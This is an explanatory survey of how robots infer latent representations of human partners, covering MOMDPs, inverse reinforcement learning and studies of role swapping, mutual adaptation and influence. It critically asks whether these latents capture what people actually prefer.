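# Learned latent representations of human partners in robotics: predicting, influencing and estimating what people want

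## What a partner latent is and what it might stand for

Some robots meet the same people repeatedly. A delivery robot passes the same office workers each morning, and an autonomous car merges past the same commuters. Both examples come from *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated lane merging. At each meeting, the robot has to choose its movements before the person has shown what they will do. The person's past behaviour is an imperfect guide, because people change how they act as they get used to the robot. For example, a driver who has found that a robot car always gives way may stop letting it in.

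A *partner latent* is a variable that summarises how a human partner behaves. It cannot be observed directly, so the robot infers it from recent interaction. It may be one of two labels, such as "yields" and "does not yield", or a short list of numbers produced by a neural network, with no agreed meaning. The robot uses it to predict what the person will do and adapt to them, and sometimes to steer them towards behaviour that suits the robot's task.

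Researchers do not agree on what the variable stands for. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) allows that it could be the person's willingness to adapt, their strategy for the task, or their reward or preferences. These are very different things. For example, a robot can predict that a commuter will brake when it cuts in without knowing whether the commuter minds.

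### The robot's decision problem

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. At each moment the world is in some *state* s, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. The robot takes an *action* a, such as braking. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′. A *reward* function R assigns a number to how well things are going for the one who acts. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

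This no longer holds when there is a person in the scene. Suppose the robot car brakes in the same place, at the same speed, on two days. The driver behind slows down on Monday but pulls out and passes on Thursday. The same state and action have led to different results, so the state must be missing something that affects what the driver does.

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced the *hidden-parameter MDP* for problems with no people in them, such as swinging bats of different weights, carrying cups with different amounts of liquid, and driving unfamiliar cars. A few unseen numbers determine how each bat responds, and they stay fixed during a swing. Anyone who knew them would face an ordinary MDP. The reward function is the same for every bat.

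Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, put a partner's *strategy*, written z, where the weight of the bat had been. Transitions become T(s′ | s, a, z) and rewards become R(s, z). The strategy stays constant within an *interaction*, meaning one bounded encounter such as a single lane merge, and may change before the next one. The rule for that change, the *latent dynamics*, is

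zᵢ₊₁ ∼ f( · | zᵢ, τᵢ),

where τᵢ is the robot's record of states, actions and rewards from interaction i. Because τᵢ contains what the robot did, today's driving can alter tomorrow's strategy. This opens the door to *influence*, which Sagheb and colleagues define by two conditions: the person follows a different policy from the one they would otherwise have followed, and the robot's own expected reward goes up. Other formulations loosen the timing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives z a transition function of its own, so that a partner can switch strategy partway through an episode.

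R(s, z) is the robot's reward function, though it is easy to misread it as the person's, with z as the person's tastes. In the version that Xie and colleagues use, s is the robot's own state, and z appears in the reward because the robot's score depends on what the other party does. For example, a car rewarded for slowing traffic earns less when the other driver's strategy is to swerve around it. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris did not need z in the reward. Adding it accounts for the partner's effect on the robot, but does not yet describe what the partner would like.

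### Holding a belief about someone

A robot cannot measure z directly, but it can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of z, and revise it with new evidence. Suppose a driver belongs to one of two *human types* (a finite set of partner models over which the robot holds probabilities). A "follower" slows behind a braking robot car 80% of the time, and an "avoider" does so 20% of the time. The robot starts at even odds. After it sees the driver slow once, the probability of "follower" rises to 80%, and after a second time to about 94%. If drivers change type between meetings one time in ten, the 80% after the first meeting falls to 74% before the second begins.

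The robot makes that revision in two steps. It carries the old belief forward through the rule for change, then reweights each possibility by how well it predicted the new observation. The same two steps appear in the *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP, a planning model in which the robot sees some state variables and must infer others. Separating the two kinds of variable lets the robot maintain a belief over only the ones it can't see. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that might be at any of 100 horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. If all three are uncertain, the belief must cover 12,500 combinations. If a pressure sensor and a gyroscope determine the depth and orientation, it must cover only the 100 positions.

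Sagheb and colleagues model interaction with a human partner as a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). The robot observes the physical state s, but not the person's strategy z or the quantity φ that governs how they pick their next strategy. A robot that plans over its whole belief about z and φ can find it worthwhile to edge towards a lane just to see how a driver reacts. Sagheb and colleagues point out that methods that learn a latent with neural networks usually lose this ability. These methods keep a single best guess of z and plan as though its true value will be revealed at the next step, so the robot has no reason to probe.

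### Learning z without labels

In the example of followers and avoiders, a person defined the types. Often this isn't possible, and the robot has to learn its own representation of partners from raw experience. LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method from Xie and colleagues, does this with a pair of neural networks.

The training data are pairs of consecutive interactions, with no labels for the partner's strategy. An *encoder* turns the robot's record of one interaction into an *embedding*, a point in a learned continuous space. A *decoder* takes that embedding, along with the robot's state and action at some moment in the next interaction, and outputs a probability distribution over the robot's next state and reward. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability the decoder assigns to what actually happened. The decoder receives only the embedding from the earlier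 interaction, so its predictions can use only what those few numbers capture about that interaction.

The encoder does better to assign two partners different values of z if they would give the robot different experiences, since otherwise the decoder will mispredict at least one of them. But separating partners who act alike for different reasons does not reduce the prediction error, so a driver who yields out of courtesy and one who yields out of fear can share the same z as long as their yielding looks the same to the robot.

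The information in the latent code depends on what the decoder must predict. *TacStyle* (2026), a method for personalising robots that work by touch, trains its latent "style" to help predict the robot actions in a set of demonstrations. Demonstrations that reflect different preferences can contain different actions in the same state, so the paper describes the style as carrying preference-relevant information. That is reasonable when preferences are why the demonstrations differ, but the style would also encode a demonstrator's stiff wrist if doing so helped to predict the actions.

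### From behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, a separate tradition, tries to recover the person's own reward function. It starts from observed behaviour in an MDP, adds an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, and looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of merging, where one could learn how a typical driver trades speed against safety from recorded trajectories of cars on a freeway entry ramp.

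The assumption matters a great deal, because people are not perfect optimisers. A common choice is *noisily rational choice*, also called a Boltzmann policy, in which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in its simplest form, as

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where C is the set of options the person had, c is the one they took, r is their reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β says how reliably the person picks what is best for them. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73% of the time; with β = 3 it is about 95%, and with β = 0 they are tossing a coin. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around, so that each observed choice shifts the robot's belief towards reward functions under which that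 choice was likely.

The robot usually has to assume the set C, because it sees what the person did but not the other options they had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about these options can make the inferred reward worse. For example, a robot may never see a man take anything from the top shelf. If its model includes the top shelf among his options, it will infer that he does not want what is there, when perhaps he cannot reach it.

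The other weakness is that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this degeneracy and treats it as a key issue. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Modelling people's choices as noisy rules out some of these reward functions but introduces another ambiguity, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

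Mun and colleagues place their z inside a noisily rational model of the person. It is a set of weights on competing costs, such as forward progress and collision avoidance, which makes it much closer to a preference than an embedding is. The weights can be used to score a new manoeuvre if its progress and risk are known. But they also change quickly and depend on what the person believes about the robot. In the model, a driver who thinks the robot drives defensively shifts weight from safety to progress. The weights are the same whether that driver now cares less about safety or has only concluded that the robot will get out of the way.

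### Two readings of z

On the modest reading, z is a *predictive state*, a summary of past observations that is sufficient to predict future ones. It need not represent what the person wants. The idea goes back to general work on dynamical systems. In 2001, *Predictive Representations of State* by Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed describing a system's state entirely by forecasts. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its forecast is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A set of forecasts counts as a state when the forecast for every other test can be calculated from it.

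Their toy example has five positions in a row. A "float" action moves the system one step left or right at random, and a "reset" action returns it to the far right end. The observer sees a 1 only when resetting a system that is already at that end, and a 0 otherwise. Littman and colleagues show that two forecasts are enough to track the system: the chance that resetting now gives a 1, and the chance that floating once and then resetting does. These can replace probabilities over the five positions, and neither refers to a position. The researchers leave out reward because they consider only prediction, not control.

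A summary used for control has to do a little more. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set out the conditions under which an agent loses nothing by acting on a summary instead of its full history. (POMDPs are decision processes in which the agent sees the state only partially.) The summary must predict the agent's expected reward and its own next value. Predicting the next observation is enough to meet the second condition. A latent that met both conditions would be all a robot needed to do its task as well as possible. Both conditions concern the robot's own observations and reward.

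The more ambitious reading treats z as a *preference estimate*: an inferred quantity that represents which outcomes the person would rather have, including outcomes not yet offered. If a commuter has let the robot car in on twenty mornings running, "will yield" is an excellent forecast. But it doesn't show whether the commuter would like it if the city opened a second lane, or if the robot took a slower road and left them alone. That depends on why they yielded. A commuter who was in no hurry would care little, while one who feared a crash would welcome either change. Arora and Doshi make the general point, which they credit to Stuart Russell, that a reward function transfers to changed surroundings better than a policy does, because a slight change can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies.

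The two readings can overlap. Where people's behaviour follows from their preferences, an accurate estimate of those preferences will also predict behaviour well. A predictive state in the full sense of Littman and colleagues, which predicts the outcome of every possible test, would cover tests in which the robot offers the person something new, but real training data contain only the encounters that took place. Even a perfect forecast of what someone will pick can differ from what they would rather have, if they misjudge the options or cannot act on their wishes. Which reading suits the latents that robots actually use is disputed, and the name a paper gives its variable does not settle the question.

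### Three questions to ask of any latent

What a partner latent stands for depends first on its training signal. An encoder trained on the robot's next states and rewards learns whatever helps predict them, while one trained on demonstrated actions learns how demonstrations differ from one another. Some latents have no such signal, because a designer specified the types or weights in advance and the robot only estimates which of them apply. Their meaning comes from the designer's model of the person and depends on how accurate that model is.

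Methods also differ in whose reward they include. Sagheb and colleagues use separate reward functions for the robot and the human, each with its own parameters, and assume that neither side knows what the other is optimising. Many methods use only the robot's reward. Xie and colleagues state that theirs learns to influence a partner without recovering or accessing the partner's reward function. When a method includes the human's reward, it matters whether the robot inferred it from behaviour or the researchers wrote it in.

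The last question is what the researchers checked the latent against. A high score for the robot is evidence that z predicts well enough for the robot's task, but z can do that without representing what the person wants. Arora and Doshi describe a stricter test for inferred rewards, which derives the best policy under the inferred reward and measures how much value that policy loses under the true reward. This works in simulation, where a programmer wrote the true reward, but nobody has such a function for a real commuter. Researchers can still ask people what they want, which gives a *stated preference*, or offer them a choice that includes an outcome absent from the training data and see whether they pick the option that ranks higher according to the latent.

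## Drilling with two types of worker

A person places screws in three positions on a workbench, and an industrial robot drills them. Some people like the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, which finishes the job quickly. Others prefer it to wait until all three are in place. The job gets done either way, so the robot has to find out which way its partner prefers.

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) treated this difference as a hidden variable with a few possible values, which they learned from unlabelled demonstrations. They call the variable the human type and define it as the person's preference for some of the robot's actions. Earlier planners of this kind had mostly used the hidden variable for people's own intentions. A variable about the robot's actions is a better candidate for a preference estimate,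 provided the robot has a way to observe what people want it to do.

### Swapping roles

The researchers had the person and the robot swap jobs, because watching someone place screws reveals little about when they want the robot to drill. The technique comes from *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013), which took it from the training of human teams. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot updates its estimate of what they will do next. In the rotation phase, the person drills. Each time they drill, or choose not to, the robot adds a fixed bonus to its own reward for doing the same in that state.

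Nikolaidis and Shah tested this with 36 people. Before training, each person described their preferred way of working, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a different policy. One group then trained by swapping roles with a virtual robot, while the other only placed screws and graded each robot action as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, everyone chose the drilling action they wanted at each stage of the job. The robot's policy matched 96% of those choices in the role-swapping group and 75% in the grading group. After working with the real robot, the role-swapping group also agreed more strongly that it had acted "exactly according to my preference" (4.74 out of 5, against 3.12).

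Both measures compare the robot with what people said they wanted, so they are better evidence about preferences than a prediction score would be. But people made their choices after training, and Nikolaidis and Shah point out that role swapping also lets the person adapt to the robot, so some of the 96% may come from people moving towards the robot's way of working.

Nikolaidis (2014), in the master's thesis *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, found that the learned policies were also not robust when people changed their behaviour after training. The bonus applies only to states that came up in training, so a screw placed out of the usual order can put the robot in a state it has learned nothing about. Human types were meant to help by pooling demonstrations from people who work alike, so that a newcomer would only have to be matched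 to a group instead of training the robot from scratch.

### Finding the types

Each demonstration is a sequence of alternating human and robot actions, such as "place A, drill A, place B, drill B". A type is a table of transition probabilities, where θ(i | j) is the probability that action i comes straight after action j. The probability of a whole sequence x₁, …, xₗ under type z, given its first action, is the product

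P(x | z) = θ_z(x₂ | x₁) · θ_z(x₃ | x₂) · … · θ_z(xₗ | xₗ₋₁).

Suppose that drilling follows a placement 90% of the time under one table and 10% under another. If someone drills straight after each of three placements, the probability of all three transitions is 0.73 under the first table and 0.001 under the second.

Hard expectation-maximisation finds both the tables and the groups by alternating between them. It starts with random tables and assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most probable. Then it recalculates each table by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until no sequence changes group. The method is "hard" because it counts each sequence entirely towards one type, even when two types fit it almost equally well.

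The result depends on the random start, so Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times for each number of types from two to ten. Adding types makes it easier to fit the data, even when the extra types are only capturing noise. To correct for this, they scored each solution with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = ℓ − (K/2) log n,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the data, n is the number of data points and K is the number of free parameters. With k types and |A| possible actions, K = k|A|(|A| − 1). If there are seven actions (three placements, three drillings and waiting), each new type adds 42 parameters. With 54 sequences, it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 84 to pay for itself, which means making a typical sequence nearly five times as probable. This is a strong push towards few types. The search began at two, though, so it could never have concluded that everyone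 worked the same way.

### From a type to a plan

So far, each type is only a pattern of actions. The researchers next use inverse reinforcement learning to give each type a reward function. They describe each state with a list of numerical features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. For each type, they calculate the discounted total of each feature, averaged over demonstrations.

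Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's algorithm searches for weights under which the robot would accumulate totals similar to the demonstrators'. It starts with a random policy, compares that policy's totals with the demonstrators', and gives more weight to features that the demonstrators accumulated more of. It then finds the best policy for the new weights, and repeats these steps until some mixture of the policies it has found comes close to the demonstrators' totals. The final reward function averages the weights from the second half of the run. Many other reward functions could have produced similar behaviour, because of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

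The rewards then go into a MOMDP, in which the robot can see the configuration of the workbench but not the person's type. Its reward depends on both, so drilling early earns more if the person wants early drilling. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a later review of this work, describes the person as a leader and the robot as an assistant, and sets the robot's reward function equal to the human's. By contrast, in the method of Xie and colleagues, the partner's strategy affects how well the robot does at its own task.

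A new worker first gives a few demonstrations in the robot's role. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type, and the worker drills the first screw immediately. If people who like early drilling do this with probability 0.9, and people who like to wait do it with probability 0.2, the update is

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so P(early) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82.

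If the worker then leaves the second screw undrilled, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.8, and the probability of "early" falls to 0.36. If the worker prefers a mixture, the robot would remain undecided between two types, neither of which is right.

### The drilling results

The data came from role-swapping sessions in which 18 people gave three demonstrations each, for a total of 54 sequences. When the robot took the role of placing screws, the order of its actions matched what the person did in that role 88% of the time.

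The researchers left out one person at a time and clustered the sequences from the other 17. The algorithm found two types every time. One type drilled each screw right after it was placed, and the other waited until all the screws were placed. The order of the screws made no difference. An expert who did not know how the algorithm worked labelled the participants by hand, calling the groups "efficient" and "safe". The algorithm's assignments matched the expert's labels 96.5% of the time.

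The agreement is high, although the sample is small and Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the result to a clear separation between the two groups. It shows that the algorithm can find a division that a person can also see. The expert was presumably judging the same action sequences, so the agreement is not evidence about why anybody waited, and "safe" is the expert's interpretation.

The researchers also tested how well the robot coped when people deviated from their demonstrations. Most people who worked with the real robot placed the screws just as they had demonstrated, so the researchers simulated deviations. At each step, a simulated person made a random placement with probability ε and otherwise did what the real participant had done. With no deviations, the type-based policy and the older cross-training policy earned similar rewards. As ε rose, the cross-training policy did worse,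 while the type-based policy's performance stayed steady and close to that of a policy using rewards an expert had written by hand.

Pooling demonstrations therefore solved the problem Nikolaidis had found in the thesis, at least in simulation. But the deviations were random changes in where the screws went, and the simulated people never changed their minds about when they wanted the robot to drill.

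### A robot that waits

In the drilling task, the robot had demonstrations to use before work started. A second task showed that it could also infer a person's type during the work. The robot held a large box while a person refinished its left and right sides, and it had to work out which side they wanted to do first. Demonstrations from six people gave two clusters, left first and right first. The robot tracked the person's hand with motion capture and inferred their preference using probabilities, set manually by the researchers, of where the hand would be under each preference.

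In the run that Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, the person first moves to the right. The robot's belief shifts towards "right first", but it keeps the box still. The person then walks towards the robot and slightly to the left, and the belief shifts back. Once the robot is sure enough, it moves the box to the left and rotates it so that the person can start on the left side. A robot that acted on its best guess from the start would have presented the wrong side. This robot could wait because it planned over its whole belief, including the chance that its best guess was wrong. The run demonstrates what the planner can do, but doesn't show how often waiting helps.

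The 2015 version, *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* by Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, left out the drilling data and reported a larger study of box finishing. Fifteen people gave demonstrations, which formed four clusters. Another 36 people tried the robot, and the analysis covers 30 of them. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they directed it by voice. They also found the robot more responsive with the learned types than with hand-written rewards. Average completion time did not differ significantly, though voice commands were faster in the position where the box needed only a few simple movements.

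### Is the type a preference?

The drilling study has better grounds for this reading than most methods that learn from behaviour alone, because people swapped roles with the robot and chose the actions it would later take. Nikolaidis and colleagues also assumed that what people demonstrated was what they wanted from the robot during the real task, and answers to a questionnaire afterwards supported this.

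One participant in the cross-training experiment shows why the role swap matters. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues re-examined six of the 36 people who had changed strategy or behaved inconsistently. One of them, in the grading group, wanted the robot to drill each screw as it went in. The robot hadn't learned this. In the real task, he waited for it to drill, then gave up and placed all the screws. Clustering people by how they placed screws would have labelled him a "safe" worker, although he wanted the opposite. If he had swapped roles and done the drilling, his preference would have been obvious.

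Even so, the method groups people by what they do, then fits a reward to each group. Someone who doesn't want a drill near her hands and someone who likes to finish one job before starting the next would end up in the same cluster, like the drivers who yield out of courtesy or fear. Fitting a reward function doesn't separate them, because the function is learned from demonstrations in which they did the same thing.

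In the published box study, the type looks even less like a lasting trait. The researchers told every participant to work from four positions in turn, and the box placement that suited them depended on where they stood, so the same person could belong to different types within an hour. Several participants also said they preferred to be in control of the robot. None of the four types could represent this preference about the robot's behaviour, because the types differed only in how the box moved.

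The method also assumes that a person's type stays constant across their demonstrations. The six inconsistent participants mildly challenge this assumption. One changed the order of the screws to see how the system would respond, and another switched order without noticing. These changes were mostly in the order of placement, which the two types ignore, so they don't show that people changed their minds about when to drill. Over a longer period, someone who learned to trust the robot might well change their mind about that.

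### What later work did with fixed types

Some researchers kept the fixed types and made them finer. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) had 18 people assemble an IKEA bookcase with 32 connections. They grouped people first by the order of the larger stages, such as joining the boards or attaching the shelves, and then by how each person carried out those stages. For a person left out of the training data, clustering on single actions predicted the next part needed with 69% accuracy. Clustering on stages raised this to 80%, and adding the second level raised it to 82%. Some of the remaining errors came from people who did not fit any cluster.

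Other methods let the robot revise its estimate of the partner's type. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, also cluster demonstrations and learn a reward for each cluster, in a cooking game. Their agent gives recent actions more weight than old ones, so its estimate can change if the partner switches strategy. In a study with 125 people, it improved team performance over a non-adaptive agent in two of five kitchens. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, handle sudden changes of goal. Their robot infers a switch when none of the sets of past actions it is tracking fits any goal on its list of reachable goals. It can then keep the older actions that fit the new goal, but the new goal must also be on that list.

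Some recent work still sorts partners into fixed groups. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that matches each new partner to the nearest of several learned clusters and plays the response prepared for that cluster. Nikolaidis later used a different hidden type, a person's willingness to adapt to the robot. The 2015 paper also suggested a compromise in which the robot would start from the newcomer's general type and then refine its behaviour for that individual.

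A more basic objection is that a type learned from drilling may not be useful for other tasks. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) classify the 2015 method and cross-training as ways to learn a partner's preferences, and argue that most such preferences apply only to the task they came from. They instead estimate what the partner is able to do, since that carries over to new tasks. They also warn that someone who keeps leaving an action to the robot may be unable to do it, and that a robot that looks only for preferences would wrongly treat this as a choice.

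## Carrying a table with someone who may not adapt

A person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either towards the door or away from it. The robot's sensor points forwards, so facing the door is safer, but the person doesn't know this and wants to turn the table the other way. A robot that follows its partner's preference, as the drilling robot did, would leave the room without a clear view of the exit.

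*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a robot that tries to lead the person to the better option but gives way if they won't follow. This approach, called mutual adaptation, depends on estimating how willing the person is to change. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) extended the work to repeated trials and a second task.

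### Modes and adaptability

The bounded-memory adaptation model starts from a small set of *modes*. A mode is a way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise until the robot faces the door. At each step the person follows a mode m_H and sees the robot following a mode m_R. If the two differ, the person's next mode is

m_R with probability α, or m_H with probability 1 − α.

The number α is the person's *adaptability*. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches after the first disagreement. The model also allows a small chance of a random action.

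The memory is "bounded" because the model assumes that people consider only the last k steps. Within those steps, it takes the person's most frequent mode as m_H and the robot's as m_R. In a pilot with 30 people and k = 1, the person and the robot kept swapping directions in 23% of the samples, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When the person went back to their original direction just after the robot had turned that way, the robot wrongly concluded that they had adapted. The main table experiments used k = 3.

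The mode is this model's version of the strategy z, and α controls how z changes in response to the robot. Neither comes from a neural network. The designers specify the modes, say which one is better, and limit α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

### Giving way after two disagreements

The robot can see a person's mode from the direction they turn the table, so it only has to infer α. Suppose it starts by giving each of the five possible values of α a probability of 0.2, for an average of 0.5. It learns nothing about α from the first disagreement, because the person hasn't yet seen which way the robot is turning.

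The person then insists, and the two disagree again. Someone with adaptability α insists with probability 1 − α, so the robot multiplies its five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average estimate of α falls to 0.25. If the person insisted again, it would fall to 0.17.

Whether to give way depends on the rewards. Take a reward of 20 for facing the door and 15 for facing away, with each turn of delay multiplying the reward by 0.9. In a simplified version where each attempt at persuasion takes one turn, giving way immediately is worth 15. One more attempt is worth

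0.9 × (20α + 15(1 − α)).

With α at 0.5 this comes to 15.75, so the robot should hold out. At 0.25 it is about 14.6, so the robot should give way. The MOMDP planner does a fuller version of this calculation, looking further ahead and considering what each action would reveal about α. In simulation, it also gives way after two steps to a person who never adapts.

### When the mode is hidden too

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. Joystick inputs are noisy, and pushing forwards is consistent with either bottle. The robot therefore has to infer the person's mode as well as their adaptability. It keeps a joint belief b(α, m) and updates it after each joystick input a:

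b′(α, m′) ∝ O(a | m′) · Σ T(m′ | α, m) · b(α, m).

The sum runs over the person's possible previous modes m. T is the probability of moving from m to m′, given α and what the robot has just done. It also accounts for the person's uncertainty about which bottle the robot is heading for. O is the probability of the input under the new mode m′.

For example, suppose that people push towards their intended bottle 90% of the time, and that the robot is sure the person began by aiming left. The robot then moves clearly to the right. If the person pushes left again, the average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.30, and the robot is 90% sure that they are still aiming left. The estimate falls less than it did with the table because the push might have been a slip.

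If two people pull a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so a robot carrying one has a reason to compromise with a stubborn partner. In shared autonomy, the person's joystick can't physically stop the arm from going where the robot's program sends it, so a robot that only maximised task reward would ignore the person. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The better bottle was worth 11 and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three such steps cancelled out the advantage of the better bottle.

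### What happened with real people

The table study ran online with video clips of the robot, and the analysis covers 69 people. Each person first chose which way they preferred to turn the table. To encourage them to pick the worse direction, the researchers told them the table already leaned slightly that way, and they excluded anyone who still chose the robot's direction. Of the people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference through role swapping. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to adapt.

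People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the unyielding one, though their satisfaction did not differ significantly. Its trust ratings were also no worse than the role-swapping robot's, in a test that allowed a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

In the joystick study, 51 people each used a real robot arm three times. Of the 16 with the mutually adaptive robot, nine finished the last trial at the bottle they had not originally chosen, and 12 finished at least one trial there. Only two of the 17 people whose robot always followed their preference ever changed bottles. The robot that never followed people's preference always went to the other bottle and so got the highest possible score, but people trusted it less than the adaptive one. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from trust in the robot that always followed.

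Mutual adaptation therefore came between the two extremes on performance and close to the always-following robot on trust. Both extremes are special cases of the same planner: the robot always follows if α is 0 and the bottles are equally valuable, and never follows if α is 1 or the penalty is removed.

Later experiments suggest that α is not a fixed trait. When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had kept to their own direction the first time trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them changed direction the second time. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. Several said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before. Over many encounters, this kind of learning can gradually reduce a robot's influence, as repeated lane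 merging shows.

### Asking and teaching

Persuading someone through movement alone is slow. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let the robot speak. They gave each person a second hidden number, *compliance*, the probability of following a spoken command. It is separate from adaptability because someone who resists a push might still follow a command.

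In an online study of the table task with 151 people, 60% adapted to a silent robot. Everyone adapted when the robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A third version could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", which the planner treated as an action that could raise α. This version got 79% of people to adapt, not significantly more than the silent robot. Trust ratings for the robot that gave commands were statistically equivalent to those for the silent robot, but ratings for the robot that claimed to know best were not equivalent to the silent robot's. One participant complained that "he thinks that he knows better than me". Removing "I think" brought adaptation to 90% in a follow-up with 52 people, again not a significant difference, and some participants still didn't believe the robot.

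People had no way to check the claim. Another approach lets them see for themselves why they should change. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who chooses the best response to the robot's action given their own, possibly mistaken, idea of the payoffs. After seeing the robot take an action, the person learns the true payoffs for that action with probability α, which here measures learning rather than willingness to follow. They learn nothing about the robot's other actions. This is *partial adaptation*, whereas the earlier model assumes a person who adapts takes on the robot's whole policy.

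This was tested with 60 people, who had three rounds to help a robot put as many objects as possible into bins. The robot could not lift the farther of two bottles unless the person emptied it first. A planner that assumed complete adaptation started with the nearer bottle, then assumed people would know what to do about the farther one, but six out of ten did not. The partial-adaptation planner tried both bottles in the first round, even though it predicted that it would fail and score nothing, because people who saw the failure would probably empty the bottle next time. Teams using it scored 42% more in total. The advantage was 52% in another version, in which the experimenter asked people between rounds what they would do next and told the planner whether they had learned.

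This is a much better case for influence than the table study. The person and the robot shared a goal that the experimenter had explained, and people changed their actions because they had learned something relevant to that goal. In the table task, people could tell from the silent robot's resistance which way it was turning, but not that its sensor needed to face the door.

### Acting, adapting and preferring

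The planner in the joystick study infers how the person is acting now (their mode) and how willing they are to change (their adaptability). It has no variable for what they would prefer, which is also hidden. Someone who doesn't care which end of the table goes first can look just as adaptable as someone who hates walking backwards but wants to get the job over with, much like the drivers who yield out of courtesy or fear.

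The disagreement penalty doesn't distinguish them either, because it is the same size for everyone. It makes the robot account for how long someone is likely to resist, but not for how much they mind losing. The human types in the drilling study at least had reward functions learned from people's demonstrations, whereas here the designers wrote the reward. In their later review, Nikolaidis and colleagues state that a robot acting as an "equal partner" should maximise its own reward function, which is different from the human's.

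So a robot can be right about both the mode and α and still lead someone away from what they chose. The joystick study was designed to do this. Each participant picked a bottle, and the researchers then made the *other* bottle the optimal one, to represent situations such as the chosen bottle being too heavy. "Better team performance" in the results therefore means only that more people ended up at the bottle they had not picked. Even simulated users with α = 0 sometimes ended up there. If they pushed forwards at first, the robot could get so close to its own goal before recognising them as stubborn that it carried on.

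Adding an explicit preference estimate does not necessarily prevent this. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) still cites the bounded-memory model as a guide to mutual adaptation, but some newer work represents preferences separately. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), a person and a robot carry an object past obstacles. The model estimates the person's preferred path from how people perceive risk and distance. It also tracks a "stubbornness" value that grows as the robot leads the person away from that path, and once this value passes a threshold, the robot follows the person.

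In one simulated run, the person initially prefers one path, but the robot leads them towards another. By the time they are stubborn enough to take over, they have gone so far that the robot's path is now the better choice for them too, even though their attitudes to risk and distance haven't changed. Twenty people supplied data for the model by responding to images and videos, but the performance results come entirely from simulation.

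### Do trust ratings answer the worry?

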